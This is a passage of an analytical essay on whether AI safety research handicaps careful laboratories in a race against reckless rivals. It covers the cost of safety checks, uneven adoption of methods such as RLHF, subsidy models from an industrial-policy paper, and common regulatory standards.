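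According to the post, the second premise may be the weakest. The conclusion needs a stronger version of it, in which new research increases the time that careful laboratories lose to caution. Suppose a careful laboratory loses 10% of its time to safety checks that its rival skips. After two years it is 2.4 months behind. If new research adds further checks and the loss rises to 15%, it is 3.6 months behind. But if the research lets it do the original checks in half the time, it is 1.2 months behind. Research that speeds up checks helps careful laboratories to compete, even if reckless ones ignore it.

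Evidence for the argument is limited. The post concedes that the leading laboratories have similar capabilities despite their different attitudes to safety. In Gan's model of the race, rivals slow down somewhat when one laboratory does, though this depends on how the commercial prize works. The argument is more persuasive for a costly safeguard such as LawZero's guardrail.

Reckless laboratories may also adopt a safety method because it improves their products, as happened with RLHF. Adoption is then less uneven, but the method is more likely to advance capabilities too. An outside organisation therefore can't judge a method by its commercial value alone. The most promising methods would make checks cheaper or prevent failures that customers dislike, without doing much to help train a more capable model.

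It may also matter which developer receives help. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models developers who buy computing and divide it between safety and performance. It finds that an outsider trying to reduce the danger should often subsidise the developer that cares less about safety, because the more careful one will not cut safety as far to compete. But if one developer is far more careful than all the others, subsidising that one can be better, depending on how the developers' risks combine. These results concern cheaper computing and may not apply to safety tools, but they suggest that an outside group should not automatically help the most careful developer first.

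The post proposes spending more on policy and lobbying so that every laboratory has to meet the same standards. Common standards would keep careful laboratories from falling behind because of new safeguards. They would also slow the race if laboratories had to pass the checks before continuing, but an audit that didn't limit speed would not.
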